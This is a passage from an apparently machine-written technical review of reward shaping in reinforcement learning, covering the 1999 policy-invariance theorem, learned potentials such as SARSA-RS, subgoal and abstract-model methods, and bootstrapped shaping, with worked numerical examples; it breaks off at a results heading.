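# Learning a Reward-Shaping Potential from Experienced Reward, and Whether Policy Invariance Survives

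## Reward shaping and the guarantee for a fixed potential

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A designer specifies the task through that reward, for example by giving one point for reaching the exit of a maze and nothing otherwise. Such rewards are easy to write down, but learning from them is slow. An agent that starts by acting at random may take a long time to reach its first reward, and it must then work out which of its many moves helped it get there.

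Reward shaping adds extra reward during training to guide the agent, but the agent can learn to collect the extra reward instead of doing the task. The best-known protection is for the designer to give each state a fixed number, called its potential, and to set the extra reward equal to the discounted change in potential from one state to the next. Good potentials are hard to write by hand, so researchers have tried to learn them from the rewards the agent receives in training. It is less clear that the protection still holds when the potential is learned this way.

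### States, values and updates

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states and actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward for each transition. The reward that comes with the environment is the task reward, R. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In many tasks a run, or episode, stops when the agent enters a terminal state such as a goal.

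A good policy has a high expected return, where the return of a run is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of its rewards. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so the shorter route has the higher return. V(s) is the expected return from state s under some policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. V\* and Q\* are these values under the best possible policy. An agent that knows Q\* can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q\* in each state.

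The agent does not know these values and has to estimate them. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after each transition from s to s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

This is a temporal-difference update. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) recall in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the table converges to Q\* if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the rewards are bounded, and exploration and the learning rate both shrink to zero.

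A corridor with three cells, s0, s1 and s2, and a goal at the end shows why this can be slow. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and γ is 0.9. The true values V\* are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Suppose the table starts at zero, α is 1 and the agent walks straight to the goal each time. The first run corrects only the entry for stepping from s2 into the goal. The second run corrects the entry for stepping from s1 to s2, and the third corrects the one for stepping from s0 to s1. A corridor of a hundred cells would take a hundred such runs.

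### Riding in circles

An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for moving in the right direction. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried this with an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it. The agent learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. This was not a failure of the learning algorithm, because part of every lap headed towards the goal and earned reward, while the rest incurred no penalty. A circle of the right size is also a stable way to ride a bicycle.

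Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates the problem with a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move, a step forward gives +2 and a step back gives −1. An agent can then step back and forth indefinitely, gaining 1 per round trip, and eventually collect more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

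Klassen repairs this by giving the four positions the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adding the difference to the reward for each move. A forward step still earns the bonus of 3, but a backward step now loses 3. The total reward for the round trip is therefore −2, the same as without the bonus.

### The 1999 theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, and let the shaping reward for a transition from s to s′ be

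F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor that the agent already uses. The agent trains on R + F. Then the policies that are optimal for R + F are exactly those that are optimal for R alone. This property is policy invariance. It holds for every fixed Φ, including a useless or misleading one. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace a similar result back to Porteus in 1975, who called it the transformation method.

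The proof takes a few lines. Follow a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up its shaping rewards with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. The γ²Φ(s₂) terms in the second and third brackets cancel in the same way. The sum telescopes, and after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) state in *Calculus on MDPs* that if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). (Episodes that end need a condition on the potential of the terminal state, usually that it is zero.) Because the first state does not depend on the policy, shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s₀), from the return of every policy from that state, so their ranking does not change.

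The same argument works from any state, so for every policy the shaped Q(s, a) equals the original Q(s, a) minus Φ(s). Klassen derives the corresponding result for Q\* by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, which relates Q\* in one state to Q\* in the next. Since Φ(s) is the same for all actions in s, shaping doesn't change the differences between their Q-values, or the difference in value between a policy and the best one. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the optimum under shaping also falls 0.05 short on the task reward. This is reassuring because practical training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

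An agent can earn shaping reward by staying in a loop, but no more than it would by leaving. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that summarising the theorem as "loops earn no shaping reward" is too strong. If a state has potential −1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that stays there forever collects 0.9 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.1 on every step, for a discounted total of 1. An agent that leaves at once for a state with potential 0 collects 0 − (−1) = 1, and nothing more if it then stays among states with potential 0.

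Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that potential-based shaping is the only additive form that is safe in every environment. A result by Jenner and colleagues shows why. If a bounded shaping reward adds up to the same total along all endless runs from any given state, it must come from a potential. A shaping reward of any other form must therefore add up to more along one run than along another from the same start. If the difference is 0.5, then in an environment where the agent can choose between those two runs and the task reward favours the one with less shaping reward by 0.1, the shaped agent picks the wrong run.

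The converse holds even if the designer knows more about the environment than the 1999 proof assumed. Ng and colleagues required safety under arbitrary transition probabilities, whereas Jenner and colleagues let the designer know in advance that certain transitions are impossible, such as diagonal jumps in a grid. Their result assumes that wherever a state has two possible successors, the environment could offer the agent different actions for reaching them.

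Someone who knows more about a particular environment may find a bonus that is not potential-based but still does no harm there. Using it means giving up the guarantee of potential-based shaping, which holds without that knowledge.

### A fixed potential as a starting guess

Policy invariance concerns only the optimal policy, so it leaves open how the shaping reward affects learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for an agent with a table of Q-values, potential-based shaping has the same effect as initializing the table with Φ.

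He compared two learners. The first receives shaping rewards and starts from some table Q₀(s, a). The second receives only the task reward and starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Feed both the same transition. The first learner's correction is proportional to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

The second learner has no shaping term, but its estimate for s′ is higher by Φ(s′) and its estimate for s is higher by Φ(s). These differences have the same effect on its update as the shaping term has on the first learner's. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, and they still differ by exactly Φ(s) after this update and every later one.

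For the learners to also behave alike, their action choices must depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state. Wiewiora calls this an advantage-based policy. Examples include always taking the action with the highest Q-value, ε-greedy choice, which takes a random action with a small probability ε, and the softmax rule, which gives smoothly increasing probability to actions with higher Q-values. Choosing actions in proportion to their Q-values does not qualify. With values of 1 and 2, the second action has a two-thirds chance of being chosen, but adding 10 to both values reduces that chance to about 52%.

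*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) dismisses the equivalence as resting on unrealistically strict conditions, including that both learners see the same sequence of samples. This seems too harsh for tabular learners. Two learners with equal action probabilities at every step are equally likely to meet any given sequence of experiences, so requiring the same samples is largely unnecessary. The objection is stronger for neural networks, which have no separate entry for each state to initialize, and Bahrpeyma warns against extending the equivalence to nonlinear function approximation without further argument. Wiewiora advised people with discrete states to initialize the table instead of using a shaping reward, but thought shaping might still be useful where states are continuous.

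Wiewiora's result also implies that a potential that is far too low can make learning much slower than no shaping would, even though the guarantee still holds. Starting values matter most in tasks where the agent has to find a goal. He cites earlier work in which a learner with starting values below the true ones may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach a goal. With starting values above the true ones, the time is polynomial in a deterministic environment.

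### The best potential is the answer itself

If a potential acts as a starting guess, the obvious thing to guess is V\*. With Φ = V\*, the shaped optimal value is V\*(s) − V\*(s) = 0 in every state. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, worked out what this means for single steps. The expected total reward for action a in state s becomes

R(s, a) + γE[V\*(s′)] − V\*(s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s).

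This is 0 for the best action and negative for every other action. The numbers below are for the corridor, with the goal's potential set to 0.

| Step | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 |
| s1 to s2 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| s2 to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| s1 back to s0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 | −0.171 |
| s2 back to s1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |

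A mistake now costs something at the moment the agent makes it. News of the goal no longer has to travel back one cell per run, and even an agent with no regard for the future would learn the right policy. Zou and colleagues call this shaping optimal for credit assignment, the problem of deciding which actions caused a result. (Where transitions are random, the zeros and negatives hold only on average.)

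We can also check the theorem on the corridor. An agent that goes s0, s1, s0, s1, s2, goal gets the task reward on its fifth step, so its unshaped return is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. Its shaped return is 0.9 × (−0.171), or about −0.154. The difference is 0.81, which is Φ(s0). The direct route has an unshaped return of 0.81 and a shaped return of 0, so the difference is again 0.81.

Even with this ideal potential, learning still depends on the Q-table's starting values. If they are zero, a correct step in the corridor earns 0 and changes nothing, so the agent learns which action is right only by trying the wrong one. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a 25 × 25 grid and recommends a starting value slightly below that of the best actions. For instance, if the corridor table starts at −0.01, the first correct step from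 s1 has a target of 0.9 × (−0.01) = −0.009. The update raises that action's entry slightly, which puts the right action ahead from then on.

The larger difficulty is that V\* is what the agent is trying to learn. *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021) observes that V\* becomes available only after learning, too late to speed it up. Designers have mostly estimated V\* from what they know of the task. In the grid-world experiments of the 1999 paper, as Klassen describes them, each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went where the agent intended with probability 0.8. Ng and colleagues therefore estimated V\* as the negative of the distance to the goal in grid steps, divided by 0.8. For a harder grid, in which the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they built the potential from the number of flags already collected and an estimate of how many steps it would take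 to reach the goal directly. These are sensible guesses, but they require a designer who knows where the goal is and roughly how hard it is to reach.

A potential learned from experience does not need that person. The rewards an agent has already received carry some information about which states lead to more reward, and the agent may have a rough estimate of value well before it has a good policy. But this estimate changes with every new reward, while the telescoping sum requires each Φ(s) to be the same when the agent arrives in s and when it leaves. Devlin and Kudenko noted in 2012 that methods that generate their potentials automatically often break this assumption. The estimate is also poor at the start of training, when guidance would help most. The question is whether an agent that uses a learned potential still learns the task its designer specified, and whether it learns that task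 any sooner.

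## Learning the potential on a simplified version of the task

V\* is the ideal potential, but an agent that had it would have nothing left to learn. A rough estimate of V\* for a simpler version of the task is much easier to get. Several methods therefore merge states into groups, estimate each group's value, and use it as the potential of every state in the group. The agent still learns the full task, with shaping reward from the simplified one.

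The simplified task usually can't replace the full one, because merging states into groups hides which state the agent is in, and where it goes next may depend on that. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out that the merged problem is no longer a true MDP, and that treating it as one can produce a poor policy. A potential doesn't have to meet the same standard, because it only needs to give the agent a useful hint.

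### Marthi's abstract model

*Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions* (Marthi, 2007) describes an early method of this kind. The designer groups the states and supplies a set of options, which are ready-made routines of several moves, such as walking to the next doorway. The agent collects experience for a fixed number of early episodes and uses it to build an abstract MDP whose states are the groups and whose actions are the options. This MDP is small enough to solve exactly, and its value function serves as the potential for the rest of training.

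Marthi reported significantly faster learning, but the method needs a lot of prior knowledge. Burden and Kudenko (2020), in *Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning*, note that his experiment with the board game Othello grouped states using the knowledge that corners and edges are desirable, and that the designer also had to construct an option for responding well within the abstract states. The agent can use its ordinary moves instead of options, but a single move may or may not carry it into another group, which makes the abstract model very random. The agent also receives no shaping until it has finished the model.

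### SARSA-RS, step by step

*Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning* (Grześ and Kudenko, 2010) presents SARSA-RS, an algorithm that learns the values of the groups without the model, using temporal-difference updates while the agent learns the task itself. It builds on SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but updates towards the value of the action the agent will take next instead of the highest value available.

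The method needs two grids over the same state space. The fine grid has a table of Q-values for the real policy. The coarse grid lumps neighbouring fine states into cells and has one value V(z) for each cell z. Both tables start at zero. After each move from s to s′ with task reward r, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It finds the cell z′ that contains s′ and adds one to a counter t, the number of steps since the last coarse update.
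2. It passes r through a function chosen by the designer, which gives the coarse learner's own reward r_v.
3. If r_v is not zero, or if the agent has entered a new cell, it updates the cell it came from and resets t to zero: V(z) ← (1 − α_v)V(z) + α_v[r_v + γᵗV(z′)].
4. It computes the shaping reward F = γV(z′) − V(z), so that Φ(s) is simply V(cell of s).
5. It picks the next action a′, usually the one with the highest Q-value and occasionally a random one.
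6. It updates the fine table: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + F + γQ(s′, a′)].

Suppose the agent passes from cell A to cell B and then reaches a goal worth 1, which has its own cell. Let γ be 0.99 and α_v be 0.1, as in the 2010 experiments. On the first success, V(B) rises from 0 to 0.1. The agent then gets a shaping reward of −0.1 for leaving B, although it got none for entering, which matters for the guarantee. Suppose that on the next run the agent crosses from A into B after eight steps in A. V(A) rises to about 0.009, and the shaping reward for the crossing is 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.009, or about 0.09. The fine learner now gets a reward at the border of B, well before it reaches the goal.

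Most steps keep the agent in the same cell z, where the shaping reward is γV(z) − V(z) = −(1 − γ)V(z). With V(z) = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this is −0.005 per step. Over k steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −(1 − γᵏ)V(z), which is exactly the change in the cell's value from a delay of k steps. The agent is therefore penalized immediately for lingering in a cell with positive value. If V(z) is negative, it receives a small positive reward for staying.

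The coarse table learns sooner because information about a reward has to pass through fewer entries. At a learning rate of 1, a fine table needs a hundred successful runs to learn the corridor of a hundred positions, while a coarse table with 20 positions per cell needs only five. The coarse table also stores only one number per cell, whereas the fine table stores one for every action in every state.

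None of this helps the agent find its first reward. Until then every V(z) is zero and so is the shaping.

### Mountain Car with an edited reward

Grześ and Kudenko tested SARSA-RS on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. In their version, the reward was 1 for reaching the top on the right and −1 for reaching the top on the left. They divided position and velocity into grids of three sizes and averaged the results of 10 runs on each.

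| Fine grid | Fine states per coarse cell | Episodes | Total reward, SARSA | Total reward, SARSA-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 × 21 | 4 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 40 × 40 | 8 | 20,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 100 × 100 | 20 | about 47,000 | 1,500 | about 7,200 |

SARSA-RS's advantage over SARSA grew from less than double to nearly fivefold as the grid got larger. Both learners still did worse on larger grids, with SARSA's average per episode falling from 0.15 to about 0.03 and SARSA-RS's from 0.25 to about 0.15. The coarse cells also covered more fine states as the grid became finer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a bigger problem from that of a coarser potential. Because these figures cover all of training, they show which learner improved earlier, not which had the better policy at the end.

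In step 2, Grześ and Kudenko gave the coarse learner an edited version of the task reward, with every negative value replaced by zero. The coarse table therefore recorded only that the left hill brought no gain. A state from which the car was bound to reach the left top had a true value near −1, but its potential could not fall below 0. Grześ and Kudenko allowed such edits because, in their view, shaping should not obscure the reward from the environment. If the potential were fixed, the edit could not change which policy is best, since the 1999 theorem covers any Φ. But a designer's judgement still went into a potential that was supposed to come from experience. The experiments include no coarse learner with the unedited reward, so we can't tell how much of the speed-up depended on the edit.

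In *Learning Potential for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning with Tile Coding*, Grześ and Kudenko learned a state-value function V to use as the potential while learning the action values Q. Tile coding covers a continuous state space with several overlapping grids and estimates a state's value by adding up one weight from each grid. They used finer tiles for Q and usually coarser ones for V. In tasks with both gains and penalties, they recommended dividing the reward used to learn V by 10. Since values scale with rewards, this shrinks the potential to about a tenth of its size. The potential still favors the same states, but it has much less weight against the task reward.

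They ran 30 repetitions of each test. Shaping helped in Mountain Car. In a car-parking task, it made results more stable but improved them only when the parking area was doubled. They attribute this to the longer distance to the goal. Another possible reason is that V, the coarse learner, was coarser than Q only in the large version. Both had the same tiles in the small version, and only Q's number of tiles along each dimension was doubled for the large one.

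A third task, steering a boat across a river with a strong current, better isolates the effect of the number of actions. Shaping helped more with 40 possible steering directions than with 5, and an additional test with 20 fell in between. This is expected because adding actions increases the number of Q-values to learn but not the number of V-values. In both boat tests the gap narrowed late in training, and Grześ and Kudenko suggested switching the shaping off at some point.

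### Optimistic potentials for R-max

The 2010 paper also has a method for agents that learn a model of their environment. It extends R-max, an algorithm that counts where each action has led. Until R-max has tried an action m times in a given state, it plans as if that action brought the highest possible reward, which leads it to explore. After m tries, it plans again using the observed frequencies. R-max guarantees that the number of suboptimal steps stays within a polynomial bound.

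R-max assigns the same optimistic value to every action it hasn't tried, so an untested action far from the goal looks as good as one beside it. Adding a potential can distinguish them. *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) shows that R-max keeps its guarantee if the potential is admissible, meaning that Φ(s) is never below the true value of the best action in s. If the potential is too low, an unexplored passage could look worse than a known route, and the agent might never try it. The 1999 theorem doesn't need this condition because it concerns which policy is best, not whether the agent will find it.

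Grześ and Kudenko get an admissible potential by starting with a model in which nothing blocks the agent and every action has its intended effect. In a maze, this means no walls and no slipping. Values in this model are at least as high as the real ones, so they can serve as Φ from the first episode. The agent then corrects the model with the same experience R-max collects, and recomputes Φ whenever R-max replans.

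These corrections can go too far. Suppose a forward move succeeds with probability 0.8. The obstacle-free model starts with one imaginary success for that move. If the agent slips on its first real try, the model has one success and one failure, so its estimate drops to 0.5. The potential may now be too low, and R-max may stop exploring before further tries correct it.

The repair step runs once R-max has gone k episodes without any action reaching m tries. For each action still short of m, the algorithm counts the missing tries as successes, then recomputes Φ and plans again. If the earlier potential was too low, the new one makes the agent explore again. Grześ and Kudenko call the repaired potential admissible "in the sense of the value m". The qualification is needed because, with m = 5, an agent that slipped on both of its first two tries would still have an estimate below 0.8 after the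 repair. The potential is then as optimistic as five tries could justify, which is the same standard of accuracy that R-max uses.

The experiments used 30 runs in a maze where moves went as intended with probability 0.8 and slipped sideways otherwise. Each move gave a reward of -0.01, and reaching the goal gave 1. Plain R-max collected the least reward. A hand-coded potential based on straight-line distance to the goal did much better, and the uncorrected obstacle-free model matched it after about 50 episodes. This is not very surprising, since planning in a grid without walls is roughly the same as measuring distance. The version that corrected its model as it went did best. All four learners ended up with equally good policies, so they differed only in how fast they learned.

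This result comes from only one maze, where the agent knew the rewards in advance and learned from experience only where its moves led. Grześ and Kudenko (2009) say in *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that when rewards are unknown, the designer must supply an estimate above the true average, and that the guidance gets less accurate the further the estimate is above that average. The method therefore has an advantage over SARSA-RS at the start of training, when there is no reward to learn from, but only because someone has given the agent the goal's location.

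### Subgoals in place of cells

A grid of cells is practical for two or three variables, but not for a robot arm with 25 sensor readings, where even ten intervals per reading would give 10²⁵ cells. *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* keeps the SARSA-RS updates but groups moments of an episode instead of regions of the state space. A person lists a few subgoals in order. Everything before the first subgoal forms one abstract state, everything between the first and the second forms another, and so on, so n subgoals give n + 1 abstract states. When the agent reaches a subgoal, it updates the value of the abstract state it has just left, using the discounted task reward it collected in that state.

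The potential now depends on the agent's progress as well as its position. The same spot in a corridor can have different potentials before and after the agent reaches a subgoal, so the 1999 theorem applies only if we include progress in the state.

Okudo and Yamada, who developed the method, asked ten people without expertise in choosing subgoals to pick two for a four-room grid and two for a pinball-like game with obstacles. Five others described how they would teach a robot arm to pick up a box and move it. All five gave the same two subgoals: reach a position for grasping the box, then grasp it.

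| Learner | Four rooms: episodes until runs take 50 steps | Pinball: episodes until runs take 500 steps | Robot arm: final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human subgoals | 33.0 | 115.3 | 0.67 |
| Random subgoals | 36.3 | 147.3 | 0.43 |
| Fixed bonus potential at human subgoals | 59.6 | 157 | 0.49 |
| No shaping | 51.8 | 163 | 0.63 |

Human subgoals did best throughout, although the robot-arm figures are averages of only five runs and the difference between 0.67 and 0.63 is small. The fixed bonus used the same human subgoals without learning their value and did worse than no shaping in two of the three tasks. So at least part of the benefit came from learning the potential, not just from knowing good subgoals.

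Random subgoals were nearly as good as human ones in the four-rooms task. Okudo and Yamada explain that about 65% of the randomly chosen states there lay on a best path, compared with about 20% in pinball. On the robot arm, the agent with random subgoals did much worse than the unshaped learner. Okudo and Yamada argue that in pinball, policy invariance would let the random-subgoal learner catch up with enough training. That may be so, but after 200 rounds of training, the arm still did worse with random subgoals than without shaping.

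They also compared their method with SARSA-RS using three groups of states. Grouping states worked better in the four rooms and in pinball, while grouping by subgoals worked better on the arm. Neither method helps at first, and the paper leaves open how to choose initial values better than zero.

### When the fine learner is a neural network

SARSA-RS depends on the coarse table learning faster than the fine one. Replacing the fine table with a neural network can remove that advantage. A network generalises, so one experience can improve its estimates for many states, whereas each coarse cell still needs several visits of its own.

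Burden and Kudenko combined the SARSA-RS potential with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by a version of Q-learning. The potential helped slightly in a game of catching falling squares and in a navigation task with a puddle to avoid, but it slowed learning somewhat in Mountain Car. SARSA-RS had looked very strong on Mountain Car with tables, so we can infer little from the 2010 results about its use with networks.

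Burden and Kudenko responded by returning to an explicit abstract model, as Marthi had done, but they built it automatically. They divided the state space into cells by cutting each state variable into equal intervals, then let the agent explore for 500 or 1,000 episodes without training the network. The agent recorded which cells it could reach from which others, and a single observed crossing was enough to add a link to the model. They then solved the model and used its values as the potential. Shaping with this potential beat both the plain network and the SARSA-RS version in all three tasks.

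Burden and Kudenko made the comparison by elapsed time, including the exploration phase. Exploration episodes ran quickly because the network did no learning in them, but they increased the number of episodes by 50% to 100%. Burden and Kudenko say the results look similar when the curves are shifted to account for the extra episodes. On a physical robot, where each episode takes time and causes wear, one would want to count the extra episodes in full.

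Their potential also depends less on the task reward than the one in SARSA-RS. In Mountain Car they used the rewards that the agent had collected between cells. This performed poorly in the puddle task, because an exploring agent often takes bad routes between two cells and those routes then determine the estimate. For that task and the catching game, they gave every crossing a reward of −1 and specified the goal cells by hand. The potential then reflects only the number of crossings to the goal and not the puddle. They also gave the shaping reward only when the agent changed cells. For γ below 1, this omits the −(1 − γ)V(z) term for steps within a cell, so the shaping is no longer exactly potential-based.

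### When the grouping is wrong

In all of these methods a designer chooses the grouping, even if only by setting an interval size, and experience can't correct it. For example, a thin wall might divide a coarse cell, with states worth 0.9 on the goal's side and 0.3 on the other. If the agent visits both sides equally often, the cell's value settles near 0.6. An agent that enters on the wrong side from a neighbouring cell worth 0.4 then gets a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.4, or about 0.19, for moving to a worse place. More experience only makes the estimate of 0.6 more precise. With a fixed potential, leaving the cell cancels the bonus, so the agent loses only time.

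Leaving out a variable can do the same damage. In Mountain Car, the car has to roll backwards to gather speed. A potential learned on a coarse grid that recorded position but not velocity could not distinguish a useful run-up from a failed attempt, and would tend to penalise both. Grześ and Kudenko warn that missing features lead the agent to learn wrong information and that irrelevant ones slow the coarse learner. They call choosing the abstraction "a mixture of art and engineering". Burden and Kudenko say that larger groups of states make the abstract task easier to solve but the resulting potential less useful.

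Canonaco and colleagues give a condition for when a fixed potential is good enough to help value iteration, which computes V\* from a known model by repeatedly updating every state. If the value estimates start at zero, shaping lowers the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given accuracy when the potential's largest error, max |V\* − Φ|, is smaller than the largest value, max |V\*|. The saving can be modest. With γ = 0.99, a largest value of 1 and a target accuracy of 0.01, the guarantee takes about 460 rounds without shaping and about 390 with a potential that is never off by more than 0.5.

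An agent learning from trial and error can gain more than that, because a good potential also affects where it explores. But it has to use the potential before the estimate is finished. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022), which plans over a set of subgoals in the background and can use their values for shaping, notes that those values may be inaccurate because the learned models are wrong or because planning has not yet caught up. A better grouping would not fix errors caused by the delay in planning.

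## Using the learner's current value estimate as the potential

A Q-learner can estimate the value of a state by looking up the highest Q-value it has stored there. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses this estimate, multiplied by a constant, as the potential. The method, BSRS, needs no grouping of states, abstract model or extra episodes, and it takes a one-line change to an existing program.

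It is less obvious why shaping should help in BSRS than in SARSA-RS, because the potential in BSRS is a copy of the learner's own current value estimate. In SARSA-RS, the coarse table learns sooner than the fine one, so it can provide information that the fine learner doesn't yet have.

### The modified update

Write V(s) for max Q(s, ·), the learner's current estimate for state s. BSRS sets

Φ(s) = ηV(s),

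where the designer chooses the number η, called the shape-scale. The shaping reward is then γηV(s′) − ηV(s). Q-learning normally moves Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), so with shaping the target becomes

r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) − ηV(s).

Setting η to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. With η = 2, the learner counts the next state's value three times and subtracts twice the current state's value. The potential changes whenever Q does, so it changes between updates, whereas in Devlin and Kudenko's work it changes between the steps of a run.

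Repeated updates might never settle, because each one also changes the reward for the next. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that they do settle for some values of η. The proof assumes a table and full updates, meaning that every entry jumps all the way to its expected target at the same time. Take two tables whose entries differ by at most d. Their best values in any state also differ by at most d. After one full update, the term −ηV(s) contributes a difference of at most |η|d, and the term γ(1 + η)V(s′) contributes at most γ|1 + η|d. The new tables therefore differ by at most

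(|η| + γ|1 + η|) d.

If the factor in brackets is below 1, every update brings the two tables closer together, and all starting tables end up at the same limit. (Mathematicians call such an update a contraction.) For positive η the condition is η + γ + γη < 1, which gives η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). For η between −1 and 0 it reduces to γ(1 + η) < 1 + η, which always holds. The proven range is therefore

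−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

### Where the values settle

At the limit, an update changes nothing, so the limiting value V∞ satisfies

V∞(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ(1 + η)E[V∞(s′)] } − ηV∞(s).

Moving the last term to the left gives (1 + η)V∞(s) on that side. The quantity (1 + η)V∞ now obeys the ordinary Bellman equation for the task reward, whose only solution is V\* (Adamczyk and colleagues write it V₀). It follows that

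V∞ = V\*/(1 + η) and Φ∞ = ηV\*/(1 + η).

The theorem as printed gives the potential as V\*/(1 + η), but the proof correctly gives ηV\*/(1 + η). Setting η to 0 switches shaping off, so the potential must then be zero, whereas the printed formula gives V\*.

The learned Q-values converge to Q\*(s, a) − ηV\*(s)/(1 + η). The subtracted amount is the same for every action in s, so shaping doesn't change the ranking of actions. In the corridor from earlier, the true value of s1 is 0.9. With η = 2, the table would hold 0.3 for s1 and the potential would hold the other 0.6. Stepping back to s0 would be worth 0.129 instead of 0.729, so the best action would still lead by 0.171.

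A positive η therefore splits V\* between the table and the potential. The potential's share is a third for η = 0.5, two thirds for η = 2 and ten elevenths for η = 10. A negative η makes the potential negative wherever values are positive. At η = −0.5, for example, Φ∞ is −V\*, and the shaping reward discourages progress.

Adamczyk and colleagues show that no fixed potential reproduces the BSRS updates, not even the final potential supplied from the start. V changes between updates, so two successive updates would each require a different potential. BSRS also lacks the head start that a fixed potential gives, because its potential starts at zero when the value table is initialized to zeros.

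### The proof covers a small part of the range used

The proven range is narrow when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, the upper limit is 0.01/1.99, or about 0.005. Adamczyk and colleagues used this discount factor in their Atari experiments, where they tried values of η from 0.5 to 10 and got the best overall results near 2, about 400 times the limit. At η = 2, the factor in the proof is 2 + 0.99 × 3 = 4.97, so the proof doesn't rule out that a full update makes an error almost five times larger.

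A made-up task with one state and one action shows how such a large η can still work. The action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The terminal state has potential 0, so the target is 1 − ηQ and the correct limit is 1/(1 + η). Q starts at 0.

| η | Learning rate | Q after updates 1 to 5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.688 | settles at 0.667 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | never settles |
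| 2 | 1 | 1, −1, 3, −5, 11 | diverges |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.17, 0.219, 0.253, 0.277 | settles at 0.333 |

A full update multiplies the error by −η, so when η exceeds 1, each update overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update instead multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1 × (1 + η). For η = 2 this factor is 0.7, so the error shrinks without overshooting. At this learning rate, the error in the one-step task would keep shrinking for any η below 19.

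Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that the proven range could be widened, and their code repository, *ShapedRL* by JacobHA, lists better bounds as future work. For full updates, no wider range can hold in every environment. Suppose the agent can only alternate between two states, A and B, and gets a reward of 1 each time it leaves A. Each full update multiplies the error in the difference between the two values by −(η + γ(1 + η)), whose size equals the bound in the proof. With γ = 0.8, the limit on η is 0.111. At η = 0.2, this error grows by 16% per update and changes sign each time, even though the error in the average of the two values shrinks faster than it would without shaping. A better bound would have to assume something about the environment or account for the learning rate. With a learning rate α, this example converges whenever α(1 + η)(1 + γ) is below 2. For η = 2 and γ = 0.99, a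 learning rate below about 0.33 is enough.

### Results on grids, Atari games and simulated robots

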